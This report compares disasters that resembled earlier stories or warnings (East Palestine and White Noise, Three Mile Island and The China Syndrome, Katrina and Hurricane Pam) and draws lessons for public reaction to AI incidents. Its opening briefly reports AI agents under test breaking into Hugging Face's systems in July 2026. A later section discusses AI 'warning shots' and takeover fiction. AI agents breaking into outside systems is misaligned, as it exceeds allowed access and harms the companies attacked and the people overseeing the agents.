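# Disasters That Matched an Existing Story: How Fiction and Earlier Warnings Shape Public Reaction, and What This Implies for AI Incidents

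## What does it mean for a disaster to match a story people already know?

Some disasters resemble a story or warning that was already in circulation. *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident at a nuclear power station, opened twelve days before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Engineers and newspaper reporters had described the flooding of New Orleans years before Hurricane Katrina. Researchers in psychology, political science and communication have asked whether people who know such a story take the real event more seriously or dismiss it because they have heard it before. The question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, after decades of takeover films and expert warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people called it "Skynet Day", after the hostile computer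 network in the *Terminator* films, and others called it a publicity story.

A smaller and older case raises most of the difficulties. In 2021 a crew was filming an adaptation of *White Noise*, Don DeLillo's 1985 novel about a family that flees an "airborne toxic event", around Ohio. Ben Ratner, a café owner from the town of East Palestine, signed up as an extra with his family. *After a train derailment, Ohio residents are living the plot of a movie* (Goodman and Russell, 2023) describes his scene, in which he sits in a traffic jam of people trying to escape the fumes after a freight train has hit a tanker truck. The film reached Netflix on 30 December 2022. Five weeks later, on the evening of 3 February 2023, a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed and caught fire less than a mile from Ratner's house, and officials told his family to leave. "The first half of the movie is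 all almost exactly what's going on here," he told CNN.

The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, traced the derailment to a wheel bearing that overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, and the first evacuation zone covered about 2,000 residents. On 6 February a contractor deliberately breached five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a flammable gas used in making plastic, and burned off the contents. The railway company, Norfolk Southern, and its contractors had told the incident commander that the cars might rupture. The board later judged that they had been wrong and that the burn had been unnecessary. Nobody reported an injury.

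People reacted to the coincidence in different ways. Ratner pasted his own face onto the film poster and sent it to friends. A DeLillo scholar told CNN that it was a coincidence, though one that felt like life imitating art. Writers on conspiracy channels took it as proof of a plot. Marland's (2023) analysis for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, also titled *White Noise*, quotes a post that called the film "predictive planning" and added, "they're mocking us."

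### Fiction, warnings and rehearsals

Fiction can give a very large audience pictures and a sequence of events, including an idea of what comes next. A novelist or film-maker can do this without claiming that the events are likely. DeLillo was not forecasting a derailment in Ohio, and nobody reading his book would have known to inspect a wheel bearing.

An expert, official or journalist who issues a warning makes a claim about the world, usually to somebody who could act on it. This report counts the claim as a prior warning if it was public and documented. After a disaster, critics can cite it against the people who did nothing. It is often unclear how closely a warning must match the disaster to count. In 2017 Jeff Kurtz, a retired locomotive engineer and union official, complained to an Albany newspaper that trains had become so long that the driver could not see the end of them. After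 the East Palestine derailment, critics of the railways cited similar complaints from rail unions, although the part that failed was a bearing.

Official exercises are the least visible of these accounts. In an exercise, agencies rehearse an invented emergency with the people who would have to handle a real one. In 2004, for example, federal, state and local officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane striking New Orleans. Hardly anyone else knows the scenario, so it can do little to shape public expectations before a disaster. If a similar disaster then happens, the exercise may do more damage to officials than any film, because it proves that they had considered the possibility.

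### How close a match is

How closely *White Noise* matches the derailment depends on what one compares. The film began streaming five weeks before the derailment, but the novel came out thirty-eight years before it. The film and the real event share a freight train, a toxic cloud and an evacuation, but not much else. The film's accident begins with a collision, while the real one began with a worn-out part, and the novel's chemical, Nyodene Derivative, is invented. Futurism wrote that the similarities ended at the premise. Ratner, who was living through the evacuation, thought half the film was nearly exact.

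The case is weaker than it first looks, because few people may have known the story beforehand. According to Netflix's *Top 10 Week of December 26* (2023), subscribers watched 14.75 million hours of *White Noise* in its opening week, against 127.25 million hours of the week's leading film, *Glass Onion*. What's on Netflix's *Netflix Top 10 Report* put the opening three days at about 6.5 million complete viewings, calculated by dividing hours watched by running time. The chart in Adweek gives another 14.34 million hours for the second week, which brings the total to roughly 13 million viewings worldwide in ten days. The novel had readers too, but most Americans who heard about the parallel in February 2023 had probably not seen the film. They learned of the film and the derailment from the same news item, so the film can't have shaped their expectations. It could only give them a way to talk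 about the derailment afterward.

### Louder, quieter, or a different culprit

One prediction is amplification, in which people who know the story react more strongly to the disaster than they otherwise would, because they can picture what might follow and the event seems to confirm something. The rival prediction is discounting, in which they react more weakly because the event looks like fiction, exaggeration or old news. Booker Horror's *WHITE NOISE (Don DeLillo, 1985)* describes a version of discounting in DeLillo's novel, where network television ignores the toxic cloud and a local man asks, "Does this kind of thing happen so often that nobody cares anymore?" Different people can also react in these two ways at once, so a national opinion poll could show no change even if both effects were strong.

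A match may also change whom people hold responsible without changing how much they worry. In *During Disaster*, a study of how crises affect policy, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain that officials who can present a disaster as unforeseeable escape some of the blame, because it then looks like chance rather than human failure. A well-known earlier account makes that defence harder to use. The conspiracy theorists in Ohio took the same reasoning to an absurd extreme, concluding that somebody must have arranged the disaster because a film had shown it.

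The timing of the coverage offers little evidence that *White Noise* amplified the national reaction. Ratner was telling CNN about the parallel by 8 February. Yet Marland cites a Media Matters count that found only two and a half hours of coverage on the three main cable news channels from 3 to 14 February, and none from the 10th to the 12th. Her own data show public interest jumping on 13 and 14 February, mainly because of one *New York Times* article. Snopes (2023) dates right-wing commentators' interest to 12 February and links it to a political group's video claiming that the media were ignoring an ecological disaster in Ohio. One hashtag that spread in those days, #OhioChernobyl, refers to a real disaster rather than the film. On this evidence, complaints about media silence did more to spread the news than the resemblance to fiction did. The sparse early coverage isn't good evidence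 of discounting either, since a Chinese balloon over American airspace and an earthquake in Turkey and Syria were competing for the same airtime.

### Some terms for the public reaction

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the definition, as DeLeo and colleagues explain, to sudden and relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at practically the same moment. A standard example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether a disaster will have that effect. School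 shootings, for instance, seize attention but seldom change the law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) notes that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after such an event, so the outcome depends partly on who mobilises. East Palestine fits most of the definition, but its ten days of thin coverage conflict with the requirement that everyone learn of the event at once. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of the public discussion of ChatGPT, would extend this kind of analysis to product launches, which need not harm anybody.

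A frame is an organising idea about what an event is an example of and who or what is responsible for it. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happens When Two Crew Members Are Operating 141 Freight Cars* mentions the film *White Noise* near the start, then presents the derailment as an example of cost-cutting, with two rail workers and a trainee in charge of a very long train. Its writer admitted that the cause was still unknown. The article used the film as an introduction but took its frame from a labour dispute the previous autumn. A news story can therefore refer to fiction without using it to interpret the event.

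Slides by the psychologist Paul Slovic, of the research institute Decision Research, define signal value as the perception that a mishap gives new information about the likelihood of similar or worse ones. They list the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as a high-signal event alongside Bhopal and Chernobyl, even though *Challenger* killed only seven people. Signal value helps explain why events that technical experts rate as minor can cause great public concern, a puzzle that *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) set out to answer. Because signal value depends on new information, an event that matches an earlier warning can lead to either amplification or discounting, depending on whether people already believed the warning. Someone who had heard the warning and doubted it learns a good deal when the event occurs, and may start to believe the warner's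 gloomier claims as well, while someone who had accepted it long ago learns very little.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as having been predictable once it is known. *The Inconvenient Public*, a work on product liability, describes how, after an accident with a consumer product, the manufacturer finds it obvious what the user should have done, while the user is just as sure that the manufacturer should have improved the design. The same bias affects how people read earlier stories and warnings. Before February 2023, a reader could take the chemical spill in *White Noise* as satire of suburban life or as a device for writing about the fear of death, but afterwards it was hard to read it as anything except a prediction.

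### Which kind of priming?

Cultural priming is the effect that stories and warnings already in circulation have on how people interpret a later event. It is easily confused with priming in laboratory psychology, which is a brief effect of one stimulus on the response to the next. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" a fraction of a second faster if they have just seen the word "doctor". These effects usually fade within seconds or minutes, and some famous claims that such cues also change behaviour did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. A film seen five weeks before a disaster, or a novel read in college, would have to influence people in some other way, through memory, conversation and repeated retelling.

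Political scientists use "priming" in another sense. In *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder reported experiments in which they edited television newscasts so that some viewers saw more coverage of one issue, such as defence. Those viewers then gave more weight to the president's record on defence when they rated his overall performance. Cultural priming may include a similar change in the standards people use to judge. For example, a public raised on stories of corporate cover-ups may judge a railway first on its honesty. But cultural priming also covers more basic matters, such as whether people recognise an event as dangerous at all.

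### Forgotten stories and the missing comparison

People notice a match only after a disaster has happened. They search a huge number of films, novels and warnings for something that resembles it, and they don't count the stories that never matched a disaster.

A rough calculation shows how surprising a match should be for toxic derailments. The United States averaged 1,705 derailments a year between 1990 and 2021, according to PolitiFact. Ohio alone had more than 500 in ten years, or about one a week, according to WYSU (2023). Most do little harm. But an investigation by journalists at the University of Maryland's Merrill College found that about once every two months a derailed train spills at least 1,000 gallons of hazardous material, and that nearly half of those spills led to evacuations. That comes to almost three evacuations a year. If they fall at random, the chance of at least one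 is about one in four in any given five weeks and about 95 per cent in a year. A film about a toxic derailment would therefore very likely be followed within a year by a real one that forces an evacuation.

The arithmetic doesn't account for Ratner, because a derailment in a town that had supplied extras was unlikely. But the production had used places and people around Ohio, and a derailment near any of its locations, or in an actor's home town, would have made nearly as good a headline. Another train derailed in Delaware County, Ohio, on 25 January, nine days before East Palestine, when the film was already on Netflix. That train carried no hazardous materials, and its derailment isn't part of the *White Noise* story.

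The novel shows how loosely people can match a story to a disaster. DeLillo published it shortly after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed nearly 4,000 people. In *White noise, black clouds revisited*, Zaretsky (2010) matched it to the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which involved neither a train nor a toxic cloud over a college town. Because the novel fits an oil spill and a freight train accident equally well, it did not predict either in any useful sense.

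This kind of selection probably favours cases in which the story amplified the public reaction. If a familiar story leads the public to ignore a disaster, the disaster is less likely to become famous, and fewer people will look for the story it resembled. A collection of well-known matches will therefore overrepresent strong reactions.

The other problem is that researchers can't observe the same derailment in a world where nobody had made the film, so they have to find substitutes. They can look for a similar accident without a famous story attached, but East Palestine also had a towering plume of black smoke and the arrest of a reporter at a press conference, either of which could have drawn attention by itself. They can compare people who saw the film with people who did not, but people who choose to watch a satire about a chemical disaster may already have differed from everyone else.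 An experiment that assigns viewers at random removes that difference, but it measures reactions to a disaster that the participants are not living through. Even the reaction of Ratner, who experienced both the film and the disaster, can't settle the matter. He couldn't finish *White Noise* when he tried to watch it again a few days after the derailment, but by then he had also spent a night watching the fire from his house.

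## How much did The China Syndrome shape the reaction to Three Mile Island?

*The China Syndrome* opened in more than six hundred American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Twelve days later, on 28 March, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and partly melted. Very little radiation reached the surrounding area, and the accident killed nobody. More than 100,000 people nevertheless left their homes, according to the nuclear commentator Jack Devanney, and public support for new reactors dropped. Some later accounts attribute the reaction, and much that followed, to the film. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *How THE CHINA SYNDROME Brought Down The Nuclear Power Industry* (2019) makes the claim in its title.

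### The film and its sources

Jane Fonda plays Kimberly Wells, a television reporter who usually covers stories like singing telegrams. While visiting a California nuclear plant, she and her cameraman witness a near accident, which the utility later calls a routine malfunction. Jack Godell, a control room supervisor played by Jack Lemmon, finds evidence of shoddy construction but can't get his employers to act on it. He takes over the control room with a guard's pistol so that Wells can put him on the air, and the police break in and shoot him dead. Earlier in the film, a physicist warns Wells that an overheated core could melt through the plant's floor and "render an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable". The title comes from a 1960s joke among nuclear experts about molten fuel sinking through the earth towards China.

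The argument about the film began before the accident. *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a history sponsored by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how supporters of nuclear power sent information packets to news organisations to counter the film. They accepted that a severe accident was possible but insisted it was highly unlikely, and one utility executive said the film had "no scientific credibility". Fonda maintained that it attacked greed rather than nuclear energy. Mike Gray, who conceived the project and co-wrote the script, was franker in private. A month before the release, he told Henry Kendall that the film explained "the fundamental horrors of nuclear technology". Kendall was a leader of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had been challenging the industry over reactor safety since 1971.

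Three of the film's advisers had changed sides in this dispute. Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned together from General Electric's nuclear division in 1976, after a combined 54 years at the company. They called nuclear power "a technological monster that threatens all future generations". The engineer in the film who tells Wells that she is lucky to be alive is named Greg Minor.

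The script also drew on real accidents. In the film, a stuck gauge shows too much water in the reactor, so the operators let water out and nearly expose the core. A stuck gauge had misled operators at the Dresden plant outside Chicago in 1970, but it read low, so they added too much water. At Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open, but the water level in another part of the system made the operators worry that there was too much. A similar sequence had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator closed a valve in time. That year, the engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted a report on how the water level in that part of the system could mislead operators. The reactor's manufacturer and the NRC received drafts, but neither pursued them.

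Michelson's drafts show that only the timing of the match between the film and the accident was a coincidence. He and the scriptwriters had both been studying ways reactors could go wrong, and one of those ways caused the accident. The film-makers needn't have known about the drafts, which were not a public warning.

### A small audience before the accident

The film took about $4.35 million in its opening weekend. At an average ticket price of roughly $2.50, that is 1.7 million people, or less than 1 per cent of Americans. Even if it had kept selling tickets at that rate until the accident on 28 March, only about 3 per cent of Americans would have seen it by then. It eventually took $51.7 million, so most of its audience already knew about Three Mile Island when they bought their tickets. An encyclopedia article, also titled *The China Syndrome*, suggests that a chance event, the accident,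 may have helped this film's popularity more than any other's.

Journalists could still pass the film's story on to people who had never seen it. Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*, a course page that summarises research by Wills (2006) and Mazur (1984), describes reporters going to showings near the plant and treating the film as their "inside view". They relied on it because few of them knew anything about reactors and nobody could look inside this one. *Time* and *Newsweek* both drew explicit parallels with the film. An executive at an industry association complained that Jane Fonda had produced the whole thing. According to Wills, the coverage attributed much of the fictional utility's malice to Metropolitan Edison, which ran Three Mile Island.

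In *Rotten to the Core*, Shaw (2013) treats the film, along with the idea of an "energy-media complex", as having helped to frame the accident for the public in the United States and abroad. The film's plot explains the phrase, since Wells has to fight both the utility and her own television station to get the story on the air. Evidence about framing doesn't show how many people changed their minds about nuclear power.

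The most frightening news of the week came from an employee of the NRC, not from the film. Based on that employee's warning, the Associated Press reported that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might soon explode. Experts established within two days that it could not. According to Bowdoin College's summary of Mazur, reporters were generally accurate, and most of their factual errors began with government or company sources. The Nation's *Grace Under Pressure in Harrisburg* describes a press corps that depended on a handful of public relations men. Gray was also there, but nobody recognised him.

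### The Fermi accident of 1966

Comparing Three Mile Island with an earlier accident may help show how much the film mattered. On 5 October 1966, a loose piece of metal inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit caused a partial meltdown. The Los Angeles Times' *50 years after 'we almost lost Detroit,' America's nuclear power industry faces* (2016) reports that later inspections found no radioactivity had escaped and that nobody reported an injury. The press paid little attention. Beyond Nuclear (2016), a group that opposes nuclear power, notes that the plant continued with difficulty for another six years.

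*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) offers a way to explain the difference. It traces coverage of nuclear power from 1945 to the late 1980s in television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns. It sorts this coverage into "packages", each built around a central frame and recognisable by its catchphrases and images. In the "progress" package, which dominated the early decades, nuclear power is a stage in technological development that only the backward would resist. In the "runaway" package, people have created something they can no longer control. In the "public accountability" package, companies put profit before safety and nobody holds them to account.

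A reporter who heard about the Fermi reactor accident in 1966 would mostly have known the framing of nuclear power as progress, in which a damaged reactor that harmed nobody was a technical setback. By 1979 other framings were familiar. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, public accountability and runaway technology were already the prevailing frames before Three Mile Island, so they became the main ways of interpreting the accident. *Time* put the reactor on its cover under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare".

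The later history of the Fermi accident supports this explanation. Nine years after it happened, John Fuller (1975), in *We Almost Lost Detroit*, retold it as a near-catastrophe in an industry that had misled the public about the risks. Nothing new had happened at the reactor, but the way people wrote about nuclear power had changed, four years before *The China Syndrome* opened. The thesis *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* identifies a succession of anti-nuclear arguments over 34 years, with labels such as "Pandora's Box" and "Devil's Bargain". The film was a late and very well-made example of this existing tradition.

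Fermi differed from Three Mile Island in many other ways. There was no release to report and no week of suspense, and no governor advised anyone to leave. Devanney prefers to compare Three Mile Island with the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor that made material for nuclear weapons. By his figures, Windscale released more than a thousand times as much of the most harmful isotopes, yet there was no panic and no evacuation. Windscale is a better comparison than Fermi in that it did have a release, but it was in a different country and part of a secret weapons programme. Neither comparison isolates the film's effect, because both earlier accidents also happened before there was a national movement against nuclear power.

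Gamson and Modigliani treat media discourse and public opinion as two parallel systems in which people construct meaning. They use media discourse as context for understanding public opinion, and don't claim to have measured its effect on what people told pollsters.

### What the polls show

Several pollsters had asked about nuclear power before the accident and did so again within two weeks of it. Walker reports these results:

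| Poll and question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times–CBS: "Would you approve or disapprove of building more nuclear power plants?" | July 1977: 69% approve, 21% disapprove | 5 April 1979: 46% approve, 41% disapprove |
| New York Times–CBS: the same question about a plant "in your community" | July 1977: 55% approve, 33% disapprove | 5 April 1979: 38% approve, 56% disapprove |
| Harris: building more nuclear plants in the United States | October 1978: 57% in favour | 4–5 April 1979: 52% in favour, 42% against |
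| Gallup: how important it is to build more nuclear plants | June 1976: 71% "extremely" or "somewhat" important | 6–9 April 1979: 63% "extremely" or "somewhat" important |

The size of the drop depends on the poll. Support fell by 23 points in the New York Times–CBS poll and by five in the Harris poll. Part of the gap may come from the dates of the earlier surveys. The New York Times and CBS had last asked twenty months before the accident, while Harris had asked less than six months before. If support was already falling in 1977 and 1978, the larger figure includes some of that decline. Harris had found 63 per cent in favour of expanding nuclear power in August 1975, which would fit a gradual decline, though the wording may have been different. Americans did not turn against nuclear power altogether. In the same Gallup survey of April 1979, 65 per cent opposed closing all operating reactors.

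None of these surveys was conducted in the twelve days between the film's release and the accident, so they can't separate the film's effect from the accident's. The NRC's report on the accident called the film's effect on public perceptions "immeasurable", but nobody had measured it.

The drop in support lasted. Rosa and Dunlap's 1994 compilation of three decades of polls shows opinion on new plants moving from roughly 60 per cent in favour and 30 per cent against to about 45 per cent on each side. Support recovered a little within months and then fell again. The second fall may be partly due to renewed coverage when a presidential commission under John Kemeny published its report on the accident at the end of October.

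In May 1986, weeks after the Chernobyl explosion, an ABC News–Washington Post survey found that 78 per cent of respondents opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States, but they also opposed shutting down existing plants, by 54 to 41 per cent. No thriller had opened two weeks before Chernobyl, as *The China Syndrome* had before Three Mile Island, so a very bad accident could evidently move American opinion a long way without a new film.

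### A movement, a slump and a confused week

Opposition to nuclear power was several years old by 1979. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined it in 1972, and print coverage of nuclear issues grew by an estimated 400 per cent between 1972 and 1976. In May 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 demonstrators at the site of a proposed plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire. Opponents had lost most of their referendums, including one in California by two to one, but in 1978 voters in Montana, which had no nuclear plants, approved sharp restrictions on nuclear power. In Oregon that year, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked thirty risks by how likely they were to cause death, and both groups put nuclear power first, above smoking and handguns.

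People also feared an atomic explosion well before *The China Syndrome* came out. In a 1975 Harris poll, 39 per cent believed that a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion". After Three Mile Island, 36 per cent of respondents to a New York Times poll expected the accident to produce a mushroom cloud. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the film spread this mistake, which doesn't appear in it. The film is about a meltdown.

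An existing movement doesn't explain why protests grew so much in the spring of 1979. A rally in Washington on 6 May drew between 65,000 and 75,000 people, more than any earlier demonstration against nuclear power in the country. Weimberg (1981), writing in the film journal *Jump Cut*, considered it facile to explain the outcry simply as political fallout from the accident. The film had at least one direct link to the rally, because Fonda spoke there. But to fill a rally within six weeks of the accident, the organisers must already have had contacts and supporters. Krämer, in *The Politics of Independence*, places the film within the history of anti-nuclear campaigning. Gray's letter to Kendall and the advice from the three engineers fit that account. The same movement had helped to produce both the film and the audience that was ready to believe it, so it is easy to overestimate the film's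 own effect.

The industry's economic troubles also started earlier. American utilities ordered 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 in total from 1975 to 1978. The oil crisis had raised inflation and interest rates, which hurt nuclear plants badly because they cost so much to build, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished projects and cancelled nine. *Business Week* suggested in March 1978 that the industry might collapse within ten years. So Birth.Movies.Death.'s title can't be right about why the boom ended. The same objection applies to the journalist Henry Fairlie's claim, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), that scare coverage in the news was largely to blame for the near-paralysis of American nuclear power. Public opposition may still have made it harder for the industry to recover.

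The conduct of the company and the authorities in the week of the accident is a stronger alternative to the film as an explanation for the public's fear. Fabrikant, in a paper on the accident's psychological effects, singles out the confusion among government authorities, the possibility of an explosion and the evacuation. On Friday 30 March the governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles of the plant to leave. Time reported that thousands fled. Federal officials quickly sent the area more than 230,000 bottles of a drug that protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, but the state government refused to hand them out, partly for fear of causing panic. Transcripts of the NRC's private meetings became public soon afterwards, and in one of them its chairman compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making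 decisions".

Victor Gilinsky, one of the NRC's commissioners, later said that the sight of "men in white coats standing around and scratching their heads" had shaken the public most. He was speaking from memory, and his own agency was partly at fault, but his explanation fits the local surveys. In the summer of 1979 researchers asked people in 1,500 households how useful they had found information from various sources. Sixty per cent called Metropolitan Edison's statements "totally useless", while 57 per cent rated the governor's information useful or extremely useful, and the same proportion said so of the NRC's. Many residents had taken to Harold Denton, the NRC official at the site, and some wore T-shirts thanking him. *The China Syndrome* had portrayed federal officials as bumbling and inept, so Denton's popularity suggests that the film did not dictate how people saw the accident.

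### The case as a precedent for AI

People who work on AI policy have looked to Three Mile Island for clues about how the public might react to an AI warning shot, an incident that does visible but limited harm. Some argue that the reaction would depend less on the size of the accident than on earlier discussion (including fiction), news coverage, and distrust of those responsible. They point out that earlier American reactor accidents drew less attention, although some killed people, and that European countries' reactions to Chernobyl bore little relation to how much radiation each received. One proposal based on this argument is to release realistic fiction about an AI takeover, so that the public will recognise a warning shot when it comes.

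Three Mile Island supports part of the argument for commissioning fiction. The comparison with Fermi suggests that public discussion before an accident makes a large difference to how people react to it. But that discussion included scientific disputes, court cases, demonstrations and the memory of Hiroshima, and nobody can separate the effect of a single film from theirs. The argument therefore goes well beyond the evidence, because it relies on one case that became famous partly because the accident happened so soon after the film's release.

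The claim about size is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the reaction in 1979 with the small release of radiation that experts calculated afterwards. A federal team estimated that the highest dose anyone off the site could have received was under 100 millirems, compared with a permitted 500 a year. But during that week nobody knew how the accident would end. *Time* described a genuine danger of a meltdown. About half of the core had already melted, though investigators did not establish this until the second half of the 1980s. Walker judges that if the experts had known the true state of the reactor, they would have recommended a full evacuation and Thornburgh would have ordered one. The people who left home were responding to how bad the accident might become, and their fears were closer to the truth than the company's reassurances. An AI incident could likewise frighten people,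 whether or not they had seen *The Terminator*, because its developers can't say what will happen next.

### What the film added

The clearest effect of *The China Syndrome* was to make its title a household phrase. The phrase had been a specialists' joke, though it had also appeared in the arguments over cooling systems in the early 1970s. In a 2016 retrospective on the Fermi accident, which happened thirteen years before the film, the Los Angeles Times called the worst case a "China Syndrome" incident. People can very quickly give an event a name from fiction, as they did with "Skynet Day" in July 2026.

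The film also gave the press images of a nuclear accident. There is little to see from outside a damaged reactor, and in the first days *Newsweek* illustrated its coverage with images from the film. Reporters and readers who knew nothing about control rooms could picture operators watching a gauge that gave a wrong reading. This may have made the danger feel more real, although nobody has shown how many people it affected or by how much.

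The film also provided a plot in which the company knows about the danger and hides it. That probably made Metropolitan Edison's early reassurances sound worse. *Time* said that statements by the plant's spokesman might have come from the script. But Fuller's 1975 book had already told a similar story about Fermi, and Metropolitan Edison's statements gave people good reason to distrust it. Wills considers the company's failings in 1979 much less serious than those of the utility in the film, which is willing to have a man shot. Still, in 1983 a grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison for giving false information about coolant leak tests on the damaged reactor before the accident. The company pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six others.

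## Hurricane Katrina was predicted in detail. What difference did the predictions make?

Reporters, engineers and federal planners had warned publicly, with numbers, that a hurricane would one day flood New Orleans and overwhelm its emergency services. Officials could be blamed for failing to act on these warnings, whereas nobody could blame them for failing to act on a thriller like *The China Syndrome*. Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005, flooded about four-fifths of the city and killed around a thousand or more people in Louisiana. The next morning the New Orleans newspaper, the *Times-Picayune*, ran the headline "Katrina: The Storm We've Always Feared".

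### The predictions

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, between the Mississippi River and Lake Pontchartrain, inside a ring of levees and floodwalls. These keep out water from ordinary storms, but they also trap any water that gets past them. Mark Fischetti described the danger in *Scientific American* in October 2001. Democracy Now!'s *The Drowning of New Orleans* later summarised his warning that only massive re-engineering of south-eastern Louisiana could save the city from a catastrophic flood.

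In June 2002, the *Times-Picayune* published a five-part series, "Washing Away", about the hurricane threat to New Orleans. *In Harm's Way* (McQuaid and Schleifstein, 2002) and the articles that followed it explained how the flood would happen. Joseph Suhayda, an engineer at Louisiana State University, had simulated the worst case. A hurricane approaching from the south would push Gulf water into Lake Pontchartrain for two days, raising it by five to eight feet. As the eye passed just east of the city, the wind over the lake would shift to the north and drive the water over the levees. The American Red Cross expected between 25,000 and 100,000 deaths. About 100,000 residents had no transport, and the reporters thought that more than 200,000 people might be left behind.

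An October 2004 *National Geographic* article on Louisiana's vanishing wetlands opened by describing an imaginary hurricane that killed 50,000 people as if it had already happened.

By then officials had rehearsed the disaster themselves. In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the state of Louisiana brought about 300 officials to Baton Rouge for eight days to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. Madhu Beriwal, whose company IEM ran the exercise, told the Senate in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the scenario was a slow-moving Category 3 hurricane that flooded New Orleans with 10 to 20 feet of water and killed 61,290 people. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's 2006 report on Katrina, puts the death toll at 67,000.

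FEMA publicized the exercise in a press release, *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), which described water topping the levees and the destruction of more than half a million buildings. But few people noticed. Mother Jones' *Remembering Hurricane Pam* (2005) said readers couldn't be expected to have heard of the exercise unless they worked for FEMA or lived in Louisiana.

### What the predictions got right and wrong

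| | "Washing Away" (2002) | Hurricane Pam (2004) | Katrina (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Worst case: Category 4 or 5 | Slow-moving Category 3 | Faster-moving Category 3 |
| How water enters | Mainly over the levees | Over the levees | Over the levees in some districts, through broken floodwalls in others |
| Depth in the city | Up to 30 feet | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Evacuation | More than 200,000 people left behind | 36% leave the region | 80 to 90% leave the region |
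| Deaths | 25,000 to 100,000 | 61,290 or 67,000 | About 1,100 confirmed in Louisiana by January 2006, with over 3,000 people missing |

The predictions of overtopping were right for the east of the city. Lee Butler, an engineer the *Times-Picayune* had hired, estimated in 2002 that the flood risk there might be double the official figure. Two levees met in a V, which would make the water pile up. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed the system, disputed his model. In Katrina the surge rose over the eastern levees and eroded them until they failed. *Why the New Orleans Levees Failed*, another chapter of the Senate report, attributes most of the failures around the city to this process.

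The centre of the city flooded because floodwalls broke along two drainage canals, 17th Street and London Avenue. A photo caption in The Times-Picayune's *Washing Away* had come close to predicting this, warning that the lake would back up into the canals and give the water a direct route to the city centre. But the experts didn't expect the walls to break. Suhayda said that part of a levee might fail, but added, "It's not something that's expected."

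The canal walls broke before the water reached their tops. Investigators told the Los Angeles Times (*Fatal Flaws*, 2006) that engineers had designed the 17th Street levee for the average strength of the soil rather than for its weakest layer. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Corps Gets More Blame for Katrina Flooding* discusses a later engineering paper that traced the problem to a test the Corps misread. The Corps concluded that the steel sheets under the walls needed to go no deeper than 17 feet, which saved about $100 million, but they should have gone 31 to 46 feet deep.

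The predicted death tolls were much too high. Pam's planners assumed that about 1.2 million of the region's 1.9 million residents and tourists would stay, and that about one in twenty of them would die. By Beriwal's figures, only 10 to 20 per cent stayed. At Pam's death rate, between 10,000 and 19,000 of them would have died, but later counts for Louisiana range from about 1,000 to 1,600. The larger evacuation accounts for most of the difference between prediction and outcome, but the assumed death rate was also roughly ten times too high.

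Beriwal suggests that the exercise helped get people out, because officials knew how many had died in the scenario when they acted. Her company had an obvious interest in saying so. She also credits accurate forecasts and heavy media coverage. State officials had cut pre-landfall evacuation from the exercise's agenda after FEMA judged their proposal too costly. Mayor Ray Nagin and Governor Kathleen Blanco ordered the first mandatory evacuation in the city's history. According to the House Select Bipartisan Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), they did so only 19 hours before landfall, despite having adequate warning 56 hours before.

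### Why the warnings led to so little

Schleifstein had trouble getting the warning published. He recalls that when he pitched the series in 2001, an editor dismissed it as "disaster porn". Schleifstein replied that the 100,000 residents without cars ought to know how little chance they had of getting out.

Protecting the city would also have been expensive. By 2002, scientists, politicians and some business leaders in Louisiana had agreed that the best long-term defence was to rebuild the marshes and barrier islands, which slow a storm surge, at a cost of at least $14 billion. The Corps was only beginning to study whether to raise the levees. Its engineers had calculated the existing heights with slide rules in the early 1960s, using a hypothetical hurricane that meteorologists later said could not exist.

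No one was clearly responsible for rechecking those calculations. Congress authorised and paid for the levees, the Corps built them, and local bodies took over their maintenance. Jay Combe, a Corps engineer, told McQuaid and Schleifstein that the agency acted when Congress and the president directed it to. A 1996 attempt to restudy the lakefront levees had failed, partly because of a dispute about computer models. The reporters noted that major reassessments usually followed a disaster, when there was political momentum to prevent another.

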